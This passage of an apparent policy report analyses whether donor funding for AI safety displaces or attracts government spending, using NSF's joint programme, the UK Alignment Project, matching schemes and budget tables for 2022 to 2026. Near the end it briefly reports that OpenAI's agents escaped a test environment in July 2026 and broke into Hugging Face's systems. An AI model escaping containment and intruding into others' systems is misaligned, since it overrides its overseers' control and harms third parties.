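An effect on awards would be harder to see. The committee was asking about grants that NIST had not yet made, so if NIST dropped a plan to fund RAND or another donor-supported group, there would be no cancelled contract to find. NIST might also have used the money to hire its own staff. The donor-supported group would then have lost the grant, but NIST's spending on AI safety would not have changed.

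## Joint funds and matching grants

In the cases so far, donors and governments mostly funded research separately, and each had to guess what the other would do. When they fund the same programme, officials know how much the donor is giving because they are spending the money. But joint announcements rarely include the most important figure, how much the government would have spent alone.

In the simplest arrangement, a donor gives money to an agency, which adds it to a grant competition and picks the winners as usual. Without the gift, the agency might have run a smaller competition, paid for the same one itself, or not run one at all. A US agency needs permission from Congress to accept gifts, because donors could otherwise let it spend more than Congress had approved.

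In a pooled fund, several governments, companies and donors contribute, and one of them runs the selection of projects. The host government may have started the fund only because the others agreed to join, or it may just as well have planned to pay for everything and spent less because they contributed.

With a matching grant, one side promises to pay if the other does. If a donor offers the match, a government that was already planning to spend its share can collect the donor's money without spending anything extra.

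A government can also pay the overheads, such as buildings and administration, of research that charities fund. If the charities stopped funding the research, the government would save the overheads but might have to fund the research instead.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The programme covered research on systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars and medical software, and applicants had to show how they would produce rigorous evidence of safety. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the budget was $20 million, half in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years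 and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. If that was the donors' whole contribution and the $20 million included it, NSF planned to spend three public dollars for each private one. The response coefficient would then be +3, but only if NSF would otherwise have spent none of its $15 million on AI safety. Even then, the gift did not enlarge NSF's appropriation, so the $15 million came from other research NSF could have funded.

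NSF announced awards of $10.9 million to 11 projects, just over half of the planned $20 million. Open Philanthropy may have paid for as much as 46% of the programme if NSF made no other awards, while the donors' share was a quarter if NSF spent the full amount. NSF described the $10.9 million as its own investment and did not divide it into public and private money. Adding up the two funders' announcements could therefore count up to $5 million twice.

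The projects chosen make a coefficient of +3 less likely. Most of the 11 are about robots, vehicles, power grids and other machines that learn while they operate. One team is building a system to supervise home robots and self-driving cars, and another is looking for rare traffic situations that make driving software fail. Only two are clearly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois. NSF has funded research on safe control systems for many years, so it might well have supported some of these teams without a gift. Open Philanthropy may have had more influence on the call for proposals, which mentions systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic.

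NSF has since archived the call without cancelling anything. It had planned only two competitions, and the longest grants could still run until 2027 or 2028. But there is little sign that the call led NSF to fund a permanent programme, as a donor might have hoped. NSF is now a partner in AI Forge, which covers some of the same subjects, but that programme grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan.

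### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. The project started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and UK AISI invited other governments, companies and philanthropists to join. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

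More than 800 teams from 466 institutions in 42 countries applied. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full versions, and 60 won. The awards average £450,000 per project, although some of the £27 million total is computing time. Winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

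The funders have published only a few of their contributions.

| Funders | Kind of money | Amount published |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | UK public | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity | Mostly public | C$1 million |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Public | None |
| OpenAI | Company | £5.6 million |
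| Amazon Web Services | Company | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | Company | None |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic | None |
| Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures | Investors | None |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the funders, but its categories are a little misleading. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer OpenAI's grant and may not have contributed money of its own. Anthropic, like Amazon, offered computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Canadian money goes through CIFAR's own programme rather than through the UK government. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, explains that it pays for four Canadian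 projects, at $165,000 each for the first year.

These figures put a rough limit on the public share. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million of Amazon credits, those credits and OpenAI's grant make up £10.6 million. That leaves about £16 million for all the other funders, including three governments. The British government could have paid most of that or very little. Philanthropic foundations may have provided only a small part of the money, in which case the fund is mainly evidence about how governments work with companies.

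The clearest public claim about additionality is OpenAI's statement in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and would allow the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already approved. This is believable, because UK AISI had 101 shortlisted proposals and could not fund them all. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 grants. But OpenAI did not address whether the government would otherwise have funded those 12 itself.

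### What the government would have paid

Suppose a £27 million fund contains £10 million of private money and £17 million of public money. A minister can truthfully say that private donors helped create a £27 million fund, but the effect on the field depends on what the government would have done without them and what the donors would otherwise have done with their £10 million.

| Government spending without the private money | Response coefficient | Change in the field's total if donors would not have funded AI safety | Change if donors would have spent the £10m on AI safety elsewhere |
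|---|---|---|---|
| £17m | 0 | +£10m | £0 |
| £27m | −1 | £0 | −£10m |
| £0 | +1.7 | +£27m | +£17m |

The last column matters more for a foundation that specialises in AI safety than for a company. Such a foundation would probably have spent its £10 million on other AI safety grants. In that case, a joint fund helps the field only if it increases public spending or its staff choose better projects than the foundation would have. A software company that joins for the publicity might otherwise have spent the money on a conference, so its contribution is more likely to be new money for the field.

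The government would probably have put some money into the Alignment Project even without private partners, since in 2024 it had started an £8.5 million grant scheme for AI safety without any. The £12 million added by February 2026 probably had a coefficient near zero, because the government had already launched the fund and the applicants had already applied. The coefficient could be somewhat negative if ministers would otherwise have funded some of the 41 shortlisted proposals that did not win. The effect of the original partners is much harder to judge. Ministers may have approved a larger public contribution because Amazon, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences were joining, or a smaller one for the same reason. The budget that UK AISI proposed in its funding bid, before any partner had signed, would help to settle this.

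### The second round

When the government announced the first grants, it promised a second round that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told researchers to expect it in *Our priority research areas*. AISI has since changed its plans. It says in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

In June 2026 several members of the team that ran the fund announced that they were leaving to start a nonprofit, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution, which plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Coefficient Giving then gave it $160 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the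 grant depends on how hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs.

The order of events only partly supports the idea that a donor ended a public programme by hiring away the people who ran it. The founders were still hoping to raise $100 million to $150 million when they announced their plans, so the grant itself did not cause them to leave. But they probably would not have planned so large an organisation if they had not expected donors to pay for it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for moving back to California, calls the institute his favourite job so far and says he will continue to advise it. UK AISI has not blamed the departures for the change of plan. It could also have run short of money, or decided to supervise its first 60 projects before taking on more.

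Even on the worst interpretation, the field gained far more money than it lost. Suppose a second round would have cost governments £16 million, roughly the most they could have paid for the first, and they cancelled it only because of the grant to Resolution. The grant is worth about £120 million, so the coefficient would be about −0.13. If Resolution received only the guaranteed $108 million, the coefficient would be about −0.2.

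The larger change would be in who does the research. The Alignment Project paid for 60 projects in eight countries, many of them led by people new to the field. Resolution will do most of its research in-house, with a large office in Berkeley, and has set aside only a small part of its grant for other groups. It does not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that experienced people are scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse. A donor who cares mainly about good alignment research may think the change worthwhile, but for a British minister who wanted universities to take up the subject, it would be a loss that the total does not show.

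### When a government matches donations

The Texas Research Incentive Program adds state money to private gifts for research at eight public universities, including the University of Houston and Texas Tech. Researchers at Southern Methodist University compared these universities with others outside the programme. Inside Higher Ed reported that private gifts were 37.2% higher at the universities in the programme, a difference of about $6.7 million a year. That implies they would have received about $18 million a year without it.

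Denisa Gándara, one of the researchers, suggests two reasons. The match makes each donated dollar worth more, and donors take the state's willingness to pay as a sign that the research is valuable. Some of the increase may be money that donors moved from elsewhere. If someone shifts a $1 million gift from a university outside the programme to one inside it, the gap between the two grows by $2 million although total giving has not changed. The researchers left open whether the programme widens inequality between institutions.

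In Texas, the state offered to match donations and donors responded, which suggests that a government could attract more private money to AI safety by promising to match it. The result does not show that private money attracts public money. The state's spending depends on how much the legislature sets aside for matching. When donors give more than that, some gifts have to wait for their match, and an extra donation brings in no public money that year.

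### When a donor matches a government

A donor could make the same kind of offer to a government. The terms would probably matter a great deal, judging from the earlier model of an official who has $1 billion and spends 5% of it on the field when there are no donors.

| Donor's offer | Government spends ($m) | Donor spends ($m) | Field receives ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| An unconditional $50m | 2.5 | 50 | 52.5 |
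| A dollar for every public dollar | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A dollar for every public dollar above $50m | 73.75 | 23.75 | 97.5 |

An unconditional gift mostly displaces public money. With a full match, the official loses a donated dollar for every public dollar withdrawn, so public spending stays at $50 million and the coefficient is zero. Spending does not rise because the match makes public money more productive but also less needed, as in the earlier case of complementary research.

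The last offer is best for the donor. The official gets no match for the $50 million the government would have spent anyway, so must add new money to receive one. The donor spends less than half as much as under the full match, and the field gets almost the same total. The coefficient is +1, because each donated dollar comes with a new public dollar.

This offer would be hard to enforce. A government can relabel old projects as AI safety, or cut its planned budget before the negotiations so that ordinary spending looks like an increase. The donor must also be willing to withhold the money if the government does not pay. A foundation that thinks AI safety is urgent would probably spend it on the field anyway, and an official who knows this has less reason to accept the terms. If the official expects the field to get the full $50 million regardless, the offer has the same effect as the unconditional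 gift.

Timing is another difficulty. Resolution got its grant confirmed in six weeks, while an American agency may need more than a year to get an appropriation, so a donor would have to keep the offer open for at least one full budget cycle. NSF's rules exclude one substitute for such an arrangement. Applicants to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme could not promise extra money from their own institutions, so a donor could not have used a university's contribution to make its proposal more attractive.

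### Public support for charity-funded research in Britain

British medical charities usually pay for the direct costs of university research, such as researchers' salaries and materials, and leave universities to cover the overheads. In England the government helps with these overheads through a charity support fund of a little over £200 million a year. Research England, a public body, divides the fund among universities according to how much they receive in eligible grants from charities.

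For a single university, this works almost like an automatic match. Suppose the fund is £200 million and charities give universities £1 billion in total, so each charity pound brings 20p of public money. A university that raises its charity income from £50 million to £60 million will receive about £1.9 million more from the fund. But Research England has a fixed sum to distribute, so the other universities together lose the same amount. A study of individual universities would find a response coefficient of about +0.19, while the coefficient for the country would be zero until ministers enlarged the fund.

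Ministers may still provide more support in the long run because charities spend so much. Without the fund, universities would lose more money on each charity grant and might accept fewer, and ministers would have to consider whether to pay for that research themselves. The public money therefore probably helps sustain charitable spending. The formula doesn't show how much public money charitable spending brings in, because ministers set the size of the fund separately.

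The scheme would do little for most AI safety donations because it is designed for grants that UK charities award through open competition and peer review. Much AI safety money comes from American foundations whose staff choose the recipients, and a large part of it goes to nonprofits outside universities.

### Objections to gifts to government

In *Patriotic Philanthropy*, Lemos and Charles argue that gifts to government can harm democracy even when the donors mean well. Their main example is a police surveillance programme in Baltimore. In 2016 a company began flying a plane over the city with cameras that could follow every vehicle. Two Texas billionaires, John and Laura Arnold, paid $360,000 for it. If taxpayers had paid, the city's Board of Estimates would have had to approve the contract. Because the money was private, the police did not need the board's approval, and the public learned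 about the flights only when a journalist exposed them.

A donor can offer the government money on condition that it does a particular thing, while lobbyists can only try to persuade officials. Lemos and Charles think conditional gifts are likely to influence government more than campaign spending does. Officials find the money hard to refuse because they don't have to raise taxes or borrow to get it. This gives rich people a say in public policy that other citizens lack, and voters who dislike the result cannot remove them.

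This objection conflicts with what AI safety donors want. A gift with a coefficient of +1.7 has led a government to spend public money that it would otherwise have used for something else. The donor counts that as success, but Lemos and Charles see it as the reason to worry. A gift that has no effect on public spending gives the donor less influence over policy.

Lemos and Charles concede that such gifts can do enormous good, and they consider the reply that giving to government is more democratic than giving outside it. The public has no say when a donor funds a private laboratory, but when the donor gives to NSF, civil servants run an open competition and Congress can question them about it. NSF published the rules of its programme in advance and barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

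But these rules mainly protect the choice of grantees. Donors can have far more influence over which subjects an agency funds, and peer review does not limit that. A better defence is that elected governments can refuse a gift, though this is weaker where officials have no other way to pay for work they badly want to do.

Company contributions create a conflict of interest that the Arnolds' gift did not. OpenAI and Anthropic contribute to a fund run by UK AISI, which also tests their models. UK AISI passes the contributions on to researchers, but its staff benefit from running a larger programme and might not want to offend the companies. OpenAI's assurance that it did not influence the choice of projects does not resolve this conflict. The funders did have some say over the terms, since the UK government's *The Alignment Project* warned commercial applicants that they would face extra conditions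 to meet the funding partners' requirements. Publishing each contribution and its conditions would make undue influence easier to detect.

Lemos and Charles also warn of a "hollow state", which appears to do a great deal but relies on private money and outside workers. If the donors leave, the government may no longer be able to do the work. Supporters of joint funds can answer that a gift may build public capacity, for example by paying for a laboratory that the government keeps or giving civil servants experience of running a research programme. The Alignment Project gave UK AISI's staff that experience, but several of them later moved to Resolution.

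One remedy would be to require the same approval for large gifts as for public spending. Baltimore's Board of Estimates could then have debated the surveillance flights before they began. For AI safety, legislators could ask what the agency would spend without the gift and put the answer on record. But the rule would also give opponents another chance to block the programme, and a donor who can fund a nonprofit in six weeks might not wait for approval.

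## AI safety spending by donors and governments, 2022 to 2026

The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave a total of about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Congress has let CAISI spend up to $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. Donors spend far more under any reasonable method of counting, but these figures exaggerate both the gap and how fast it is growing.

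### What donors give

Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects, took its figures from grant databases, job advertisements, announcements and private messages, so some are much more reliable than others.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Problem with the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Covers all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No published list of AI safety grants |
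| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 | A target from a page Longview has removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 | A maximum that includes animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | n/a | 100 | A plan; over $60m by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes some other causes |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | 0 | 45 | Results not yet published |
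| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Another Manifund estimate is $25m |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Partly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its $1 billion figure covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. Its $409 million figure combines its AI fund ($324 million) with a fund for catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). By 1 November 2026, its public database listed $287 million of 2026 grants from those two funds. The database leaves out the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these three amounts to the $287 million gives about $527 million.

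The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That programme also covers biological threats, computer security and AI's effects on young people. By November the foundation had not named the recipients.

A more cautious count for 2026 includes only what funders have documented or reported so far, plus Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. That comes to about $840 million, 48% more than in 2025 rather than three times as much. The final figure will probably be higher, because the year is not over and the OpenAI Foundation must have made some grants.

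Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot's own grants appear in the table for 2026, but Manifund considers such overlaps too small to change the overall picture. Several of these funders do, however, depend on the same few people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34.1 million, about as much as the fund gave in all of 2025. Almost all of the fund's growth came from the $29.0 million provided by Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder and already the dominant donor in the field.

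Donors also tend to count a grant in full when they make it, while a government budget covers a single year. Coefficient Giving's award to Redwood Research, for example, will last two years. If Resolution spends its $160 million over three years, the field will get about $53 million a year, although the full amount is counted in 2026.

All of these totals include money for things other than research. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training. BlueDot had given away $9.15 million by November, including $5.65 million to help people change careers. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and limits on AI development. If half of the 2025 money went to research, which is only a guess, donors spent about $280 million on it that year.

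### What governments spend

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an existing CAISI budget of $11 million, slightly above the $10 million ceiling, and a requested increase of $16 million, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's figure of $28 million seems to include an inflation adjustment of about $1 million.

Most of the increase would pay for CAISI's own work:

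- 34 new posts, mostly for scientists and engineers, at $3.7 million in salaries for the first year.
- About $3 million of research contracts.
- Computing, equipment and other services.
- About $0.8 million of grants, or 5% of the increase.

Outside researchers who now depend on foundations would therefore receive little of the money directly. NIST expects the increase to raise the number of published reports on advanced AI models from four to eight in 2027. That may be optimistic. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

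An agency's spending can differ from its appropriation. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST $51.0 million for AI, but the agency committed only $38.2 million of it and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. For 2026 it planned to commit $70.0 million, against an appropriation of $56.0 million. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is therefore 83% if measured by commitments and 10% if measured by appropriations. Donors could have contributed to the vacancies by hiring the same people, but AI companies and that year's upheaval in the federal workforce could also have contributed.

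Legislators disagree about how large CAISI should be. The bill to establish it in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration has requested for 2027. According to Roll Call, Obernolte withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He did not mention private funding.

Other governments have announced money in forms that are hard to compare:

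| Public programme | Amount | Rough yearly equivalent ($m) | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026 | 10 | Staff and testing |
| UK AISI | £66m a year | 87 | Staff, testing and some grants |
| Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59m in total | 19, if spread over four years | Outside research |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years | 7 | Staff and grants |
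| AI Forge | Up to $1.5m per project in its first round | 15, if it funds ten a year | University research |

These programmes total roughly $140 million a year, about a quarter of what donors gave in 2025. Public spending is higher than this, because ordinary university grants also pay for AI safety research. The National Science Foundation's 2027 budget request, for example, includes $655 million for AI, with no separate figure for safety. The table leaves out the European Union's AI Office, which started with about €46 million, because it mainly enforces the EU's AI law.

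### Three explanations for CAISI's flat budget

The next table puts the longest available series side by side.

| $m | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | 73 | n/a | n/a | 409 | Up to 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAISI and its predecessor (fiscal years) | 0 | 0 | Up to 10 | About 10 | Up to 10 |

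The donor figures for 2022 use a fairly narrow definition of AI safety and the later ones use a broader one, so donations have grown less than the table suggests. Donations have still grown several times over, while CAISI's ceiling has not changed.

Crowding out could explain this. As AI improved, Congress might have wanted to give CAISI $50 million, then left the ceiling unchanged after learning that donors were paying for similar work. As in the earlier model, nobody would see a cut.

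Donors may also have had no effect. Congress usually starts from the previous year's figure, and it had little reason to raise the ceiling for an agency that could not spend all of its AI money. The timing supports this explanation for the most recent year. Congress settled the 2026 budget in January, before donors had made most of their 2026 grants or announced their size. The administration sent its 2027 request in April, after months of preparation. Neither can be a response to the growth in giving during 2026, although both could be responses to earlier giving.

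Political priorities are a third possibility. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and put more emphasis on competition with China. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) shows that the 2027 request would raise funding for only one part of NIST's work, AI. The same request would cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House also pledged $5 billion in July for AI in scientific research, while its science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall. An administration this keen on AI could well want a larger CAISI regardless of what donors did.

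Comparing AI with other subjects at NIST ought to help, because donors have shown no similar surge of interest in quantum technology. NIST gives these appropriations:

| NIST programme | 2025 ($m) | 2026 ($m) | 2027 request ($m) | Change in 2026 | Requested change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 | +10% | +30% |
| Quantum technology | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | +45% | −31% |
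| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 | +40% | −34% |

Government funding for AI grew much more slowly in 2026 than funding for the two subjects that had not received large donations, which could be taken as evidence of crowding out. The 2027 proposal could instead support crowding in, because it would increase AI funding and cut the other two. Donors were giving generously to AI safety before both decisions, so their money cannot easily explain the reversal. A better explanation is that Congress decided the 2026 changes, the White House proposed those for 2027, and the two have different priorities.

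These budgets are also too small, relative to donations, to show a large response coefficient. Suppose Congress would have given CAISI $100 million in 2027 without donors, but gives it $27 million because donors are spending $1 billion. The coefficient is −0.07. If the same donors instead persuaded the government to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, the coefficient would be +0.02. Donors reduce government spending in the first case and increase it in the second, but in both cases each donated dollar adds close to a dollar to the field's total funding.

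### Britain and the United States

UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, although the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. Public money also makes up a much larger share of AI safety funding in Britain. If British groups received 15% of the $566 million that donors gave in 2025, or about $85 million, UK AISI and ARIA supplied more than half of the British total. If American groups received 75%, or about $425 million, CAISI supplied about 2% of the American total. Counting everything NIST spends on AI would raise that to about 11%, though much of NIST's AI work is on ordinary standards. The 15% and 75% are guesses, since Manifund does not divide the donations by country, but the difference between the two countries is too large to depend on them.

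The United States has more donor money and less public money than Britain, which looks like crowding out. But donations could explain the difference only if officials mainly notice groups in their own country, or care more about having research done at home. Researchers publish most donor-funded work, so both governments can use it wherever it is done. If officials subtracted the world's donations from what the field needed, Britain would have had as much reason as the United States to limit its own spending.

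Politics and institutions offer simpler explanations. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took a personal interest in AI safety, and ministers could put £100 million into a new taskforce without asking a legislature to write it into a spending bill. Britain also has more to gain from a public institute than the United States does. American companies build most of the leading models, so American officials have other ways to learn about them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes UK AISI as Britain's way of keeping in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents. A foundation's grant to a university does not give ministers that kind of access.

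The British example may have led some other governments to spend more and some to spend less. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But the disease study by Kyle and colleagues found that other governments cut their own spending when the United States paid for more research. An American official who can read UK AISI's test results may likewise see less need for a large CAISI, in which case British government spending would be displacing American government spending.

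### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The best evidence would come from a change in donations whose causes were unrelated to AI or public budgets. The closest example so far is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February 2022. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, more than a quarter of what the four main donors gave that year. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November and the fund closed. Some groups had to return grants they had already received, and many more never received money they had expected.

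Donor funding fell because of a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, unrelated to opinions about AI safety. Public spending then rose, as it should have if donations had been reducing it. Britain announced its £100 million in April 2023, the United States announced its AI Safety Institute that November, and Congress let the institute spend up to $10 million in 2024.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, which makes the effect of the lost donations hard to isolate. Within months, ministers who had never thought about AI safety were discussing it, and that is a far more likely reason for the new institutes than the loss of one donor. Britain's £100 million was also too much to be merely a replacement for lost donations. It was worth about $125 million, so if it was a response to the loss of $32 million, the coefficient was about −3.9. The fund might have given much more in later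 years, which would bring the figure closer to −1, but few officials outside the field would have known its plans.

The collapse is slightly better evidence against the idea that governments need generous donors to act, because two governments started programmes just after the field lost one of its largest funders. But they hired people whom donors had trained in earlier years, so earlier donations may still have mattered.

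### Good Ventures leaves some subjects

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, stopped funding several subjects, including the possible welfare of AI systems. Its reasons included its founders' limited time and the risk to their reputation. These reasons have little to do with public budgets, so the case seems promising for testing whether government spending responds to changes in philanthropic funding.

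Good Ventures' exit from funding work on the welfare of AI systems is very little evidence about whether donations crowd out government spending. Governments were spending almost nothing on the subject before the exit and did not start afterwards. If crowding out occurs, a donor's exit should lead to new public spending only when officials think the subject deserves public money and have been leaving it to donors, and there was no sign of that here. Other donors also replaced some of the money, so an official who looked at the subject a year later would have found that it still had private funding. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its main interests, and Longview has run a private fund for work on digital minds.

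A donor's withdrawal from a subject that governments already fund would be a much stronger test. For example, if Coefficient Giving stopped funding evaluations of whether AI models can help make biological weapons, CAISI and UK AISI would have to decide within a year or two whether to run more themselves.

### New money from AI companies' owners and staff

The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The money became available because OpenAI reorganised and its shares rose in value, not because Congress changed CAISI's budget. Anthropic's founders and employees also have large sums to give away, but much of the money will not be available until they can sell their shares.

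Governments have not had time to adjust their spending in response to the foundation's grants. The White House asked for a larger CAISI in April, two months before the foundation said it was finalising its first $130 million of AI grants. American officials who hear about the foundation's plans now could still affect the 2027 appropriation, but the 2028 budget will be the first full budget to reflect this money.

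Even then the evidence will be weak, because an AI boom enriches these donors and worries governments at the same time. Comparing subjects within AI safety would reduce this problem. For example, if the new donors give heavily to interpretability and hardly at all to AI control, later rounds of AI Forge might show whether public money goes to the same subjects or to the ones the donors neglect. The donors would have to publish their grants first.

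### How much more donors may give

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The figure comes from an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster. It could also be far lower, since the forecast assumes that both companies go public.

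Most of this money would go to other causes. If 5% of $40 billion went to AI safety, donors would give an extra $2 billion a year, about 74 times CAISI's requested budget for 2027. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, but that total is a poor guide to the trend because half of it is for global health charities and the organization calls the increase a one-off.

In the simplest version of the earlier budget model, an agency stops paying for a field once donors give more than it thinks the field needs. NIST's laboratories have $844 million to spend in 2026. If donors spend $280 million a year on AI safety research, NIST's director would have to believe that AI safety deserved a quarter of the combined money before spending anything on it. With an extra $2 billion of donated research, the share would be 73%. A standards agency's director is unlikely to believe that, so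 the model predicts that NIST would close CAISI, but NIST has asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget.

NIST's request is therefore evidence against full crowding out, at least for national security testing. Donors can pay for similar tests, but they cannot give a nonprofit access to classified intelligence or the authority of a government department. The officials who wrote the request may also not have known how much donors give.

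Donors are most likely to crowd out government spending on work that a public body could do but a nonprofit can do sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Governments investigate plane crashes with their own staff, and they might have set up something similar for AI accidents if nobody else had been available. Berger told the news site Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy because "it's not something where government is going to move as fast". He sees donors as paying until regulators are ready, but a legislator could conclude that regulators don't need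 to prepare because donors are already funding the work.

Much of the new philanthropic money for AI safety depends on the value of the companies that the nonprofits it funds investigate. TNW points out that a fall in AI share prices would reduce the money for independent scrutiny just when the case for it might be getting stronger. Foundations can cut their grants much faster than an American agency could get the money to replace them.
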